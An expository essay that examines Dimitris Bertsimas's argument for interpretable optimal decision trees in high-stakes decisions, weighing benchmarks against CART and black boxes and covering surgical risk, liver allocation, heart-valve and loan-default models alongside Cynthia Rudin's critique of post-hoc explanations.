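# Dimitris Bertsimas's case for interpretable models in high-stakes decisions

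## What Bertsimas claims, and the test of optimal trees on 53 datasets

Dimitris Bertsimas is a professor of management at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who works in operations research, the mathematics of finding the best decision under constraints. According to MIT, he has co-founded ten analytics companies. One of them, Interpretable AI, sells software built on the methods he argues for, so he has a commercial stake in the argument.

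Bertsimas prefers interpretable models to black boxes for decisions with serious consequences, such as whether to operate on a patient or grant a loan. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow from input to prediction, while a black box is too complex or too secret to follow. Many of these decisions use tabular data, meaning rows and named columns such as lab values or credit records, rather than images or text. The usual black boxes for tabular data are random forests and gradient boosting (XGBoost is a common form of the latter), two accurate methods that combine many decision trees. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, also produces black boxes. Some organisations keep the black box and use a separate method to explain its prediction afterwards, called a post-hoc explanation, but Bertsimas would rather use an interpretable model from the start.

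The interpretable model Bertsimas relies on most is the decision tree, a sequence of questions about a case with a prediction at the end of each path. *Develop More Accurate Machine Learning Models with MIP* (Bertsimas and Zhuo, 2020), a talk he prepared with his company co-founder Daisy Zhuo, uses a 30-year-old male patient to illustrate how a tree differs from a black box. The black box takes in his age, sex and test results and returns a mortality risk of 26%. A small tree checks whether he is under 25, then whether he is male, and returns the same 26% together with the reason. Experiments are needed to find out whether real trees and black boxes also give the same predictions.

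### The position up to 2020

Bertsimas's case starts with the question of who should be responsible when a black box goes wrong and nobody can inspect it. He and Zhuo raised this question, pointing to alleged discrimination by the Apple credit card and to fatal crashes involving Uber's self-driving cars, and concluded that organisations need models that "leaders and decision makers can stand behind". Interpretable AI's *Turn Data into Trusted Action*, a 2019 slide deck from Vienna that lists Bertsimas as a partner, raises the same concern. It asks who is at fault when someone dies in a driverless car accident, and whether society can tolerate not understanding what happened. It also invokes a "right to explanation" under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The deck is sales material, and its main commercial claim is that the company's software delivers both performance and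 interpretability, where older methods offered one or the other.

His 2019 book with Jack Dunn, *Machine Learning under a Modern Optimization Lens*, places this position within a wider programme. Dunn was his doctoral student and is another co-founder of the company. They state as principles that interpretability matters materially in real applications, that optimization has a significant edge over randomization, and that the ultimate aim is prescription (recommending an action), not prediction. The second principle challenges random forests in particular, because a forest gets its variety of trees by randomizing the data and features used for each one. They also state that data are an objective reality while models exist only in our imagination. On that view, there is little reason to stick with a complicated model when a simple one predicts as well.

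The boldest claim from Bertsimas's circle about how often a simple model predicts as well as a complex one comes from *Optimal Policy Trees* (Amram, Dunn and Zhuo, 2020), which extends the optimal tree method to recommending treatments. All three worked at Interpretable AI, and Bertsimas is not a co-author. They write that the kind of trees Bertsimas and Dunn developed achieve performance "comparable to black-box methods" while remaining as interpretable as a single decision tree, and they cite Bertsimas and Dunn's experiments as evidence.

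Bertsimas's case contains two claims that need different support. The first is empirical, that a well-trained interpretable model matches the black box in accuracy. The second is moral, that where a decision has to be trusted and answered for, those affected should get a model they can follow even if it predicts somewhat worse. If the first claim is true everywhere, nobody has to settle the second, because there is no accuracy to give up. The driverless-car example, however, relies on the second claim. A bereaved family would want an account of the crash whether or not the car's software was the most accurate available. But if the readable software were less accurate, it might also cause more crashes, and someone would have to decide how much accuracy an explanation is worth. The 2020 talk avoids this problem by presenting better trees as the end of the trade-off. Bertsimas and other co-authors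 treated the trade-off formally in *The Price of Interpretability* (2019).

### How optimal trees work

The standard way to grow a decision tree is CART, which Leo Breiman and colleagues published in 1984. CART starts with all the training cases, tries every feature and threshold, and keeps the split that makes the two resulting groups as pure as possible. It then repeats the process within each new group. A common measure of purity is the Gini impurity, which equals 1 − p² − (1 − p)² for a group where a share p of patients is high-risk. It is 0.5 for an even mix and 0 for a group of one kind. Computer scientists call this method greedy because it chooses the best split at each step, regardless of how it affects later splits.

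An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose patients are at high risk when they have exactly one of two conditions, A and B, perhaps because the treatments for the two offset each other. A third feature, smoking, is weakly informative because 60% of high-risk patients smoke, compared with 40% of low-risk patients.

| Conditions present | Patients | Risk | Smokers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25 | Low | 10 |
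| A only | 25 | High | 15 |
| B only | 25 | High | 15 |
| Both | 25 | Low | 10 |

CART first looks for the best single split. Splitting on A gives two groups of 50, each with 25 high-risk patients, so the impurity stays at 0.5. The same happens with B. Splitting on smoking gives one group with 30 high-risk patients out of 50 and another with 20 out of 50, which lowers the impurity to 0.48, so CART splits on smoking. At the second level, splitting the smokers by A leaves two groups that are both still 60% high-risk, and splitting them by B does no better. The two-level tree classifies 60 of the 100 patients correctly. A tree that splits on A first and then on B classifies all 100 correctly with the same number of levels. CART misses this tree because splitting on A helps only when a split on B follows.

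An optimal tree (OCT, for optimal classification tree) avoids this trap, since the method chooses all the splits together. Bertsimas and Dunn (2017), in *Optimal classification trees*, set the task as a single minimization:

(training errors ÷ errors with no splits at all) + α × (number of splits)

The first term rewards accuracy. The second adds a penalty of α for every split, so splits are worth adding only if they improve accuracy enough to offset the penalty. The tree also has a maximum depth and a minimum number of training cases in each leaf (the end of a path). The minimum prevents rules that fit only one or two unusual patients. In the example, a tree with no splits makes 50 errors and scores 1. The perfect tree makes no errors and has three splits, so it scores 3α and is the best tree for any α below one third. The analyst picks α by testing several values on data set aside for this.

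Bertsimas and Dunn searched over whole trees by turning the problem into mixed-integer optimization, which means finding the best solution when some of the choices are whole numbers or yes/no decisions. Yes/no variables represent whether each branching point splits on a given feature and whether each patient ends up in a given leaf. Constraints ensure that a patient can reach a leaf only by satisfying every split on the way. A solver then searches the possible trees, discarding whole groups of them once it can prove that none beats the best tree found so far. When no other trees remain, the best one found is provably optimal on the training data.

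Breiman and colleagues knew about the weakness of one-step splitting, but wrote that with the computers of 1984 "an overall optimal tree growing procedure does not appear feasible" for data of reasonable size. The problem is also NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large instance quickly. Bertsimas replies that solvers have improved enormously. Bertsimas and Dunn put the combined gain from software and hardware over 25 years at a factor of 800 billion, and by 2020 Bertsimas and Zhuo put it above two trillion. Software accounts for a factor of about 1.7 million in the later figure, enough to cut a 16-day calculation to under a second on the same machine. The rest comes from comparing the fastest supercomputers of 1993 and 2016, and few analysts have such machines.

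Even so, exact solution is practical only for datasets up to a certain size. The 2017 paper describes the method as practical for thousands of cases, whereas the 2020 talk advertises a million cases and 10,000 features. Local search accounts for much of that increase. It starts from a complete tree, changes one part at a time and keeps each change that improves the objective. Local search is fast and still measures each change by its effect on the whole tree, but it does not prove that no better tree exists, and whether the results should be called "optimal" is disputed.

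Bertsimas and Dunn also introduced the hyperplane tree (OCT-H), in which each split may use a weighted sum of several features. An ordinary optimal tree might split patients by whether they are over 65, while a hyperplane tree might split them by whether 0.4 times age, minus 6 times albumin, plus 2 times creatinine exceeds 10. Such a split can cut diagonally through the data, which single-feature splits can only approximate with many small steps.

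### The 2017 benchmark

Bertsimas and Dunn compared these methods on 53 datasets from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public collection that researchers use to test methods against each other. They grew trees up to four levels deep, which allows at most 16 leaves, and gave CART the same depth limit. Their measure was out-of-sample accuracy, the share of correct predictions on data that played no part in training. (Medical studies more often report the AUC, or c-statistic: the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It is more useful for rare outcomes, because a model that predicts survival for everyone is 95% accurate when 5% of patients die.)

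Optimal trees were on average 1 to 2 percentage points more accurate than CART, and hyperplane trees were 3 to 5 points more accurate. Random forests were more accurate than both. They averaged 85.8%, which was about 6 points above CART at depth four, 5 points above the optimal trees and 3 points above the hyperplane trees. An ordinary optimal tree, which a doctor could read aloud, therefore closed roughly one sixth of the gap between CART and the forests.

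Hyperplane trees did about as well as forests on the 31 datasets with two or three classes and at most 25 features, averaging 85.2% against 85.1%. Many practical problems look like this, with a yes/no outcome and a couple of dozen columns. If this comparison and the overall one both use plain averages at the same depth, hyperplane trees must have trailed forests by around 7 points on the other 22 datasets to produce an overall gap of 3.

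The tree that achieved the tie is also the less readable of the two, as Bertsimas and Dunn concede. A person can still follow its path from input to prediction by computing a weighted sum of several features at each split. But it is much harder to say whether the rule makes medical sense, or to explain to a patient which fact about them decided the prediction. With 25 features in every split, a three-split tree could contain 75 weights. The 2017 results therefore support the empirical claim most strongly for the trees that are hardest to interpret. For trees that anyone can read, they support a more modest claim, that optimization improves accuracy by a percentage point or two over CART at the same depth.

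Two later works also compared the trees with boosting. Dunn's doctoral thesis, *Optimal trees for prediction and prescription* (2018), which Bertsimas supervised, reports that across synthetic and real examples the new trees "perform similarly to random forests and boosted trees", and so remove the need to choose between performance and interpretability. The thesis covers both kinds of tree, and the earlier figures suggest that this result is due mostly to the hyperplane trees. The 2019 book extended the work, and Amram and colleagues cite it and the 2017 paper when they call the trees comparable to black boxes. By the 2020 talk, the test had grown to 60 datasets and the trees to a maximum of ten levels. A ten-level tree can have as many as 1,024 leaves, which may be too many for a person to read unless the penalty on splits keeps the tree far smaller.

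### Independent tests

Other researchers who re-examined the lead over CART disagreed for some years. Several groups found gains like those of 2017, while others found that CART did better. The most thorough attempt to settle the matter is *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (2024), a study from Delft University of Technology by van der Linden, Vos and colleagues. They used 109 real two-class datasets with between 250 and 100,000 cases each. A newer algorithm, which solves small parts of the tree once and reuses the answers, let them optimize trees exactly at sizes that the 2017 solver could not handle. They also tuned the size of both kinds of tree, which many earlier comparisons had not done.

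At the same depth limit, the optimal trees were more accurate than CART's by 1.3 points at depth three, 1.6 at depth four and 1.7 at depth five, close to what Bertsimas and Dunn had reported. When the Delft group removed CART's depth limit, however, CART was marginally more accurate than the five-level optimal trees, but its trees were five times as large. Earlier studies disagreed largely because the groups that found CART superior had usually let its trees grow without a depth limit. Van der Linden and colleagues conclude that the 2017 claim should be qualified with the words "for a given depth limit".

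The same happens in the invented example. With a third level, CART also classifies every patient correctly, but it needs seven splits where the optimal tree needs three, because after splitting on smoking it makes the same three splits for smokers and again for non-smokers. The difference was sometimes far greater in the Delft study. On a dataset about electricity prices, with 10,000 training cases, the optimal tree had eight leaves and CART's had more than a hundred, at roughly equal accuracy. This is good evidence that optimization makes an accurate tree small enough to read, which is a different part of Bertsimas's programme from the one the sales slides emphasise.

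The same study resolves an older worry that a method that fits the training data as closely as possible will also fit its noise. Bertsimas and Dunn had responded to this worry by generating synthetic data from a known tree and checking how well each method recovered that tree. But many of those tests used only 100 cases and two features, and the researchers gave the method the true depth in advance, which by itself guards against overfitting. The Delft group found that untuned optimal trees do overfit when data are scarce. With tuning, the problem disappeared, and the optimal trees coped better with noise than CART did. More data did not make the two methods converge. A depth-limited CART stops improving at some point, because extra cases only confirm the same short-sighted splits.

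Experiments in *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) give fairly clear evidence that looking ahead matters most near the top of a decision tree. The researchers collected all the trees that scored close to the best possible and measured, at each level, the share of splits that a greedy method would also have chosen. That share rose towards the leaves. This fits the example, in which only the first split requires looking ahead. Once the tree has split on condition A, even CART would split on B next. The result also suggests that searching hard near the top of the tree and splitting greedily below can provide much of the benefit of optimization with less computation.

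None of this makes a single readable tree as accurate as a forest, and work on boosting helps explain why. *Boosting Revisited* (2025) reports experiments that replaced the CART trees in boosted ensembles with optimal trees. The optimal trees helped in the first few rounds, when the ensembles were small, but on nearly all the datasets the final ensembles were less accurate on test data than those built from CART trees. The researchers conjecture that optimal trees are too similar to one another, so each new one adds little. If they are right, much of a black box's accuracy comes from combining many different and individually mediocre trees, and perfecting one tree does not reproduce that gain.

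The claim that optimal trees match forests rests mainly on hyperplane trees, which have had less independent testing than single-feature trees. The Delft study compared only single-feature trees. Olde (2022), a student thesis at Erasmus University Rotterdam, tested both kinds on 17 UCI datasets and found that neither consistently beat CART at depths one to three. That test is small and deserves little weight against 53 datasets. The Delft group's results on synthetic data weakly suggest that hyperplane trees could have an advantage. When the true boundary was a weighted sum of features, single-feature trees struggled, and unlimited CART beat the optimal trees only by growing very large. A hyperplane tree could represent that boundary with one split.

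## Surgical risk and liver transplants: optimal trees in medical decisions

Benchmarks such as the 53 datasets measure average accuracy across unrelated problems, but a hospital needs to know whether one model is good enough for one decision and whether the people affected will accept it. Bertsimas and his co-authors have built optimal trees for several medical decisions, including two with very different requirements. One is a calculator that a surgeon consults about a single patient, and the other is a rule for ranking everyone in the United States who is waiting for a liver.

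### POTTER, a risk calculator for emergency surgery

Before an emergency operation, a surgeon has to tell the patient or family how dangerous it is, often within minutes. POTTER (Predictive OpTimal Trees in Emergency Surgery Risk) is a phone app that estimates this risk. Bertsimas and Dunn developed it with two surgeons at Massachusetts General Hospital, George Velmahos and Haytham Kaafarani, and presented it in *Surgical Risk Is Not Linear* (2018). They trained optimal trees on 382,960 emergency patients from 2007 to 2013 in a national surgical database, and tested them on patients from 2014. The trees predict death, complications in general, and 18 specific complications such as sepsis.

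The title refers to a weakness of older scores, which add up risk factors as if each had the same effect in every patient. In a tree, the effect of one factor can depend on the others, so the app chooses each question based on the previous answer. A surgeon who reports septic shock might next see a question about kidney function, and one who doesn't might see a question about age. Predicting death takes 4 to 11 questions.

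| Method | How it works | AUC for death |
|---|---|---|
| ASA class | A doctor grades the patient's overall health | 0.874 |
| Emergency Surgery Score | Adds points for risk factors | 0.891 |
| American College of Surgeons calculator | Logistic regression, a weighted sum of inputs | 0.898 |
| POTTER | Optimal trees | 0.916 |

POTTER's AUC for predicting death was about 0.02 higher than that of the best older score, and its AUC for complications, 0.841, was also the highest. However, the three scores it was compared with are all simpler, and none is a random forest, a boosted ensemble or a neural network, so the result does not show whether a tree can match a black box on these patients.

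Later studies mostly confirm that POTTER ranks patients well. El Hechi, Maurer and colleagues (2021), in *Validation of the Artificial Intelligence-Based Predictive Optimal Trees in Emergency Surgery Risk*, tested it on 59,955 patients and found an AUC of 0.93 for death. Among patients who needed an emergency laparotomy, an operation that opens the abdomen, the AUC was 0.86 for death and 0.77 for complications. The drop is unsurprising because these patients tend to be seriously ill, and it is harder to rank them against each other than against a healthy 25-year-old with appendicitis. Maurer, Chetlur and colleagues (2023) found POTTER highly accurate in older patients up to age 85.

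In *The use of POTTER (Predictive Optimal Trees in Emergency Surgery Risk) calculator*, Ribeiro, Smaniotto and colleagues (2023) tested the calculator outside the United States for the first time, following 194 patients at a Brazilian hospital. The AUC was 0.89 for death and 0.86 for complications, but only 20 patients died, so the confidence interval for the death AUC is wide (0.79 to 0.98). Kaafarani co-wrote all three of these studies. The 2021 team also included Bertsimas, who listed Interpretable AI as one of his affiliations, and three other people from the company.

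The evidence that POTTER beats a surgeon's own judgement is weaker. The American College of Surgeons' *Surgeon Discusses Validation of POTTER in Emergency Laparotomy* (2025) describes it as better than surgeons at predicting outcomes. But when acute care surgeons at one large referral hospital estimated the risks of 150 patients between 2019 and 2021, their AUC for death was 0.843 and POTTER's was 0.848, a difference too small to separate them given only 23 deaths. If the app only matches experienced specialists, it would still be useful to a junior surgeon or a hospital with no specialist on duty.

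Twick, Zahavi and colleagues (2022) have also questioned how readable POTTER is. In *Towards interpretable, medically grounded, EMR-based risk prediction models*, they write that its trees have hundreds of decision nodes and dozens of levels, which makes it hard to understand how they arrive at a score. This is hard to reconcile with a maximum of 11 questions, unless the app asks for a value such as age once and the tree splits on it repeatedly. Either way, a surgeon can follow one patient's path, but hardly anyone could review the whole tree and judge whether it makes medical sense.

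Twick and colleagues add that optimal trees are still less accurate than random forests. Some of them worked for Caresyntax, a surgical software company, and they propose using gradient boosting instead, with a post-hoc explanation of how much each input raised or lowered the predicted risk. But one of their findings helps Bertsimas's case. In their data, models that used 8 to 15 risk factors from the medical literature were about as accurate as models that used up to 82 inputs.

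Following a single path can also mislead. Suppose a tree first checks whether a patient is on a ventilator and predicts high risk if so. If not, it checks for septic shock and predicts high risk if that is present. For a patient in shock who is not on a ventilator, the path lists two conditions, "no ventilator" and "septic shock", but the first is irrelevant because the prediction would be the same with a ventilator. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, proved that this redundancy can be arbitrarily large and found it in nearly all the trees they examined, including optimal ones. They warn that it could distract a physician from the symptoms that matter. Their algorithms remove the unnecessary conditions almost instantly, so the redundancy is more a fault in how people present trees than a reason to avoid them.

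### OPOM and the liver waiting list

A surgeon can overrule POTTER. A patient on a transplant list can't overrule the formula that ranks them, and every liver that goes to one person is unavailable to the others. Since 2002 the United States has ranked candidates by MELD (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease), which predicts the risk of dying on the waiting list within three months. The original version uses three blood tests:

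MELD = 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.20 × ln(INR) + 6.43

Creatinine rises as the kidneys fail, bilirubin rises as the liver stops clearing waste, and INR measures how slowly blood clots. A candidate with a creatinine of 1.5, a bilirubin of 3 and an INR of 1.5 has a MELD score of 19. If creatinine rises to 2, the score becomes 22 and the candidate moves up the list. A later version, MELD-Na, adds sodium.

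MELD is known to put women at a disadvantage. Women tend to have less muscle and so produce less creatinine, which means the same reading can indicate worse kidney function in a woman than in a man. In *Development and validation of an optimized prediction of mortality*, Bertsimas, Kung and colleagues (2018) proposed a replacement called OPOM. It uses optimal trees, trained on national transplant records, to predict whether a candidate will die or drop off the list within three months.

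They then tested OPOM in a standard simulator of US liver allocation, which estimates who would receive a transplant and who would die under a different ranking. Best Practice AI's *MIT researchers developed a model that could decrease mortality rate*, which summarises MIT's announcement, puts the benefit at nearly 400 fewer deaths a year, or 20%, though 400 is nearer 17% of the roughly 2,400 annual deaths it also cites. The figure is a forecast that depends on the simulator's assumptions about which organs doctors and patients accept, and their choices might change with the ranking.

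A more basic difficulty is deciding what the ranking should achieve. Braat, a physician writing on liver allocation, notes that the "optimal" use of donated livers is hard to define, and that MELD is less suitable for predicting how patients do after a transplant. A candidate may be close to death and also unlikely to survive long with a new liver. OPOM predicts urgency more accurately than MELD, but neither measures how much a patient would gain from the organ, so there is reason to doubt that better prediction alone settles who should come first.

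OPOM is also an awkward case for Bertsimas's argument because MELD is already interpretable. Anyone with a calculator can reproduce a score from three test results and see what would change it. A tree assigns the same risk to everyone in a leaf, so a 16-leaf tree would divide the nearly 14,000 people on the US list into groups averaging almost 900. Finer ranking requires many more leaves or extra rules for breaking ties.

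A large tree is also harder to defend to the person who ranks lower. A doctor can explain the difference between two MELD scores by showing how many points each blood test contributed. A tree may use different factors for two candidates after the first split, so there may be no single list on which to compare them. A tiny change in one test result can also move a patient across a threshold into a very different risk group. If the simulated benefit is real, though, keeping the simpler formula would mean hundreds more deaths a year, which few people would accept for the sake of easier arithmetic.

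The United States did not adopt OPOM in the years after its publication. *The rise and fall of the model for end-stage liver disease*, a 2020 review that favoured OPOM, still described machine learning only as a potential guide to national policy. MELD 3.0, the revision that took effect in 2023, adds albumin and the patient's sex. It addresses the disadvantage to women and is still a formula that a patient can check.

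### When the tree changes

Any medical model needs retraining as new patients and treatments arrive, and retraining can greatly alter a single tree. Many different trees often predict almost equally well, so a few extra cases can lead the algorithm to choose a different one. If the first split changes, everything below it can change too. A doctor who has learned to trust one set of rules may then receive a quite different set, even though no new medical discovery justifies it.

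Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023), in *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, accept that instability undermines interpretability. They illustrate the problem with data on 930 patients with sarcoma, a rare cancer. A tree trained in the usual way on half the training data had four levels and used five features. After retraining on the full training set, it had two levels and used two features.

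To remedy this, they first train many trees on random resamples of the older data, then many more on resamples of the full data. They measure the distance between two trees by pairing their most similar paths and adding up the differences in thresholds and predictions. They discard a tree from the second batch if another in that batch is both more accurate and closer on average to the first batch. The analyst then chooses among the handful that remain. In the sarcoma example, the chosen tree kept the same features after retraining, and only one threshold moved slightly.

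Choosing trees for stability reduces their accuracy. Across six medical datasets, the most stable trees were 38% closer to the earlier trees than the most accurate ones were, but their average AUC was 0.76 instead of 0.80. That loss of 0.04 is about twice POTTER's lead over the best older score. An analyst can choose a compromise between the two extremes, and on some of the datasets the trade-off was mild. Bertsimas and Digalakis ran these experiments with CART trees. They write that optimal trees are more stable than CART's but still unstable, so exactly how much accuracy a tool like POTTER would lose is unknown.

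The same experiments also compare single trees with random forests, a black-box method. POTTER's original test had no such comparison. The most accurate single trees beat random forests on two of the six datasets and came close on a third. This is encouraging for Bertsimas, but those trees averaged 56 nodes, which is a lot to read. The method also allows analysts to pick the best tree using the same held-out patients on whom they report its accuracy, and doing so would inflate the reported accuracy.

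### Do people use readable models better?

The argument from trust assumes that people who can see how a model works will know when to rely on it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, which reports four experiments with 3,800 members of the public. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The researchers varied whether the model used two features or eight, and whether participants could see its formula. The predictions were the same on nearly every apartment, so any difference in behaviour came from how the model was presented.

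People who saw the two-feature formula were clearly better at guessing what the model would predict. They were no more likely to follow its advice on ordinary apartments, although doing so would have made them more accurate. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it badly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see that figure corrected this error less than those who saw only the prediction.

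The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment itself. A warning that the apartment was unusual largely removed the difference between the groups. The difference was also absent in an experiment where participants gave their own estimates before seeing the model. A hospital could easily adopt either approach by having an app flag unusual patients or request the surgeon's estimate before showing its own.

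These results do not transfer directly to medicine, because the participants were laypeople, the model was a linear formula, and nobody's life was at stake. A surgeon might notice a strange case that a member of the public would miss. Even so, after these experiments the trust argument needs direct evidence. The POTTER validations don't provide it, because they measure the calculator's accuracy. A direct test would give two groups of surgeons the same risk estimates, show only one group the path behind each estimate, and count how many errors each group caught.

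Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also describe how a readable formula helped them design the misleading apartments. They could see that it overvalued bathrooms, which would have been much harder with a black box. Their participants did not get this benefit, so readability may help most when experts inspect a model before anyone uses it.

### A five-leaf tree for heart valves

Bertsimas's group recently built a tool small enough for experts to inspect. Patients whose aortic valve has narrowed severely can have it replaced by open surgery (SAVR) or through a catheter (TAVR). Researchers led by Michael Mack reported in 2025 that the two procedures remained comparable in low-risk patients after seven years, according to Cardiovascular Business (2025). Some groups of patients could still do better with one or the other. Stoumpou, Tysarowski and colleagues (2025), including Bertsimas as senior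 author, looked for such groups among patients at Hartford Hospital in Connecticut in *An Interpretable AI Tool for SAVR vs TAVR*. Bertsimas and other co-authors (2025) built a companion tree for choosing the type of catheter valve.

Stoumpou and colleagues matched 118 surgical patients with 118 similar catheter patients. They trained one random forest on each group to predict the risk of death within five years, which gave every patient a predicted risk under both procedures. They then used Amram and colleagues' method to fit a tree that assigns patients to the procedure with the lower predicted risk. The tree has five leaves and uses albumin (a sign of frailty), the heart's pumping strength, and two measurements of the valve area from CT scans. It tends to recommend the catheter for frailer patients and those with weaker hearts.

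The researchers estimate that following the tree would cut five-year deaths by about 20% in relative terms at Hartford and 14% at a second hospital. These estimates come from the same kind of forest predictions that the tree learned from, so they are not independent evidence that it works. The tree also needs CT measurements to sort patients, but the second hospital had none, so the researchers filled them in from patterns in the Hartford data.

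Only 18 of the 236 matched patients died, and the readable tree makes it easy to see how thinly those deaths are spread across its leaves. In one leaf that recommends the catheter, one of 16 surgical patients died and none of the nine catheter patients did. In another, the difference is also a single death. A cardiologist can find this by counting the patients in each leaf and decide to ignore those two recommendations until there are more data. The random forests that produced the predicted risks are much harder to check this way.

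## Loan default: Bertsimas and Cynthia Rudin on the same problem

The medical studies rarely compared an optimal tree with a strong black box on the same patients. Loan default allows a closer comparison because Bertsimas's company and a team around Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, have both built interpretable models on a dataset released by the credit-scoring company FICO. Rudin also wants interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, but she disagrees with Bertsimas about accuracy and about what makes a tree optimal.

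### The data and the 2018 challenge

FICO released the data for its Explainable Machine Learning Challenge. The partners in the challenge included Google and MIT, according to Quartz's *FICO is running a competition with Google*. The data cover about 10,000 real homeowners who applied for credit lines of $5,000 to $150,000 against the value of their homes. Each applicant has 23 features from credit records, such as the average age of their accounts. The task is to predict whether the borrower fell at least 90 days behind on payments within two years of opening the account. About half did, so guessing would be right about half the time.

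Accounts of the contest rules differ. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) writes that the organisers told entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018), which describes her team's entry, says only that the guidelines called for explanations, not necessarily for an interpretable model. The team submitted one anyway and received a recognition award. FICO drew nearly the opposite lesson from the contest, announcing that the winners, from IBM, Duke and New York University, had demonstrated that "complex machine learning algorithms can also be explainable".

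### The Duke team's model

The Duke model works like a set of small scorecards. The team sorted the 23 features into ten groups, which they call subscales, such as delinquency or length of credit history. Within a subscale, each feature earns points according to the band it falls in, and the total gives a probability of default based on that subscale alone. The model then combines the ten probabilities:

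risk = σ(b + α₁r₁ + α₂r₂ + … + α₁₀r₁₀)

Here r₁ to r₁₀ are the subscale probabilities, the α values are their weights, b is a constant, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability.

One input is the external risk estimate, a credit-bureau figure where higher means safer. An applicant starts with −1.094 points for having an estimate at all, then gains 0.768 if it is below 81, 0.595 if below 76, 0.748 if below 71 and 0.782 if below 64. Someone with an estimate of 73 gets 0.269 points, and someone with 33 gets 1.799. Because the team allowed only positive additions at each threshold, a worse estimate can never lower the predicted risk. Lenders need this property, called monotonicity, because an applicant would have good reason to object if a longer record of reliable payment counted against them.

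The team published full accuracy figures in a later version, *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021). They split the data into ten parts and tested each model on every part after training it on the other nine.

| Model | Type | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duke two-layer model | Interpretable | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| XGBoost | Black box | 73.2% | 0.800 |
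| Best neural network | Black box | 73.1% | 0.800 |
| Logistic regression | Interpretable | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| CART | Interpretable | 71.2% | 0.771 |
| Random forest | Black box | 69.7% | 0.757 |

The top four models are too close to separate, as each one's accuracy varied by about two points from one part of the data to another. A tie is enough for Rudin's purposes. Surprisingly, the random forest lost to CART here, although forests clearly beat CART on Bertsimas and Dunn's 53 datasets. This suggests that the team tuned the forest lightly or that these data suit forests badly, so XGBoost is the safer comparison.

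All these figures use features that the team had already grouped into bands. On the raw features, XGBoost reached only 70.9% and no neural network reached 70%. Banding, which makes a model easier to read, therefore improved the black boxes by more than the top four models differed from one another.

### Bertsimas's tree

In their 2020 talk, Bertsimas and Zhuo showed an optimal tree with the same features and described its performance as "comparable" to XGBoost's, but they gave no figure. The claim is plausible, but if the Duke results are a guide, almost any decent tree could count as comparable, because even CART comes within two points of XGBoost on this problem.

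The tree has 23 splits and 24 leaves and uses nine of the 23 features. No applicant faces more than six questions, so a loan officer could easily follow one applicant's path. Reading the whole tree is harder but feasible in an hour. Rudin cites the psychological finding that people can hold seven items, give or take two, in mind at once. By that standard, a reader can take in any single path at a glance but not the full tree. The tree is still far smaller than POTTER's, if Twick and colleagues are right that those have hundreds of decision nodes.

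The tree gives a rejected applicant a short list of conditions that led to the refusal. The Duke model shows how many points each feature contributed, so the applicant can see which one hurt the application most, but only by looking through ten scorecards. Chen and colleagues also argue that decision trees cannot easily guarantee monotonicity. A tree's thresholds are set separately in each branch, so in an ordinary tree a longer credit history could help an applicant in one branch and hurt them in another.

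Both models also depend on the external risk estimate, which is the first split in Bertsimas's tree and has its own subscale in the Duke model. The estimate is itself a summary of other risk markers, so an applicant who traces a refusal back to it finds a score that someone else calculated, which limits how transparent either model can be.

### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin starts by describing a post-hoc explanation as a second model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, the explanation could make the predictions itself and nobody would need the black box. Any explanation of a model that is too complex to follow must therefore be wrong in some cases. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, who has no way of knowing it.

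Even an explanation that always predicts the same result as the original model can give the wrong reason for it. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to judge whether a defendant is likely to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that uses race can imitate one that does not. COMPAS may still be unfair, but the imitation can't show how. She would call such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

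Bertsimas and Zhuo make the same point about loans more briefly. They criticise LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction, for failing to give "an exact global view" of the model. The argument is persuasive where a person has a right to the actual reason for a decision, but weaker where an explanation only has to help someone find faults. Rudin concedes this when she says that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed the problem with a neural network that had learned to recognise the word "portable" on X-rays instead of signs of disease.

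Second, she calls it a myth that there is "necessarily" a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, though she limits the claim mainly to structured data with meaningful features, such as credit records. Part of her evidence comes from a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms she tried differed by at most 1%. Her team gained much more by showing simple models to the engineers, who spotted mistakes in the data and in the team's assumptions. In AIhub's interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), she recalls that her first attempt with a black box was "a disaster" because its repair suggestions made no sense. This is one researcher's experience, and a team with a black box could clean its data too, though it would have fewer clues about what to clean.

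In the third step, Rudin explains why simple, accurate models should exist. For any dataset, she considers all the models whose accuracy is within a small margin of the best and calls them the Rashomon set, after the Japanese film *Rashomon*. If the set is large and varied, she argues, it probably includes at least one model that a person can read.

The FICO data show how such a set arises. Each tenth of the data contains about 1,000 applicants. If a model's true accuracy is 74%, chance alone would typically shift its measured accuracy on 1,000 people by about 1.4 points in either direction. A scorecard, a neural network and a boosted ensemble whose accuracies differ by half a point are therefore practically indistinguishable, even though they make predictions in completely different ways.

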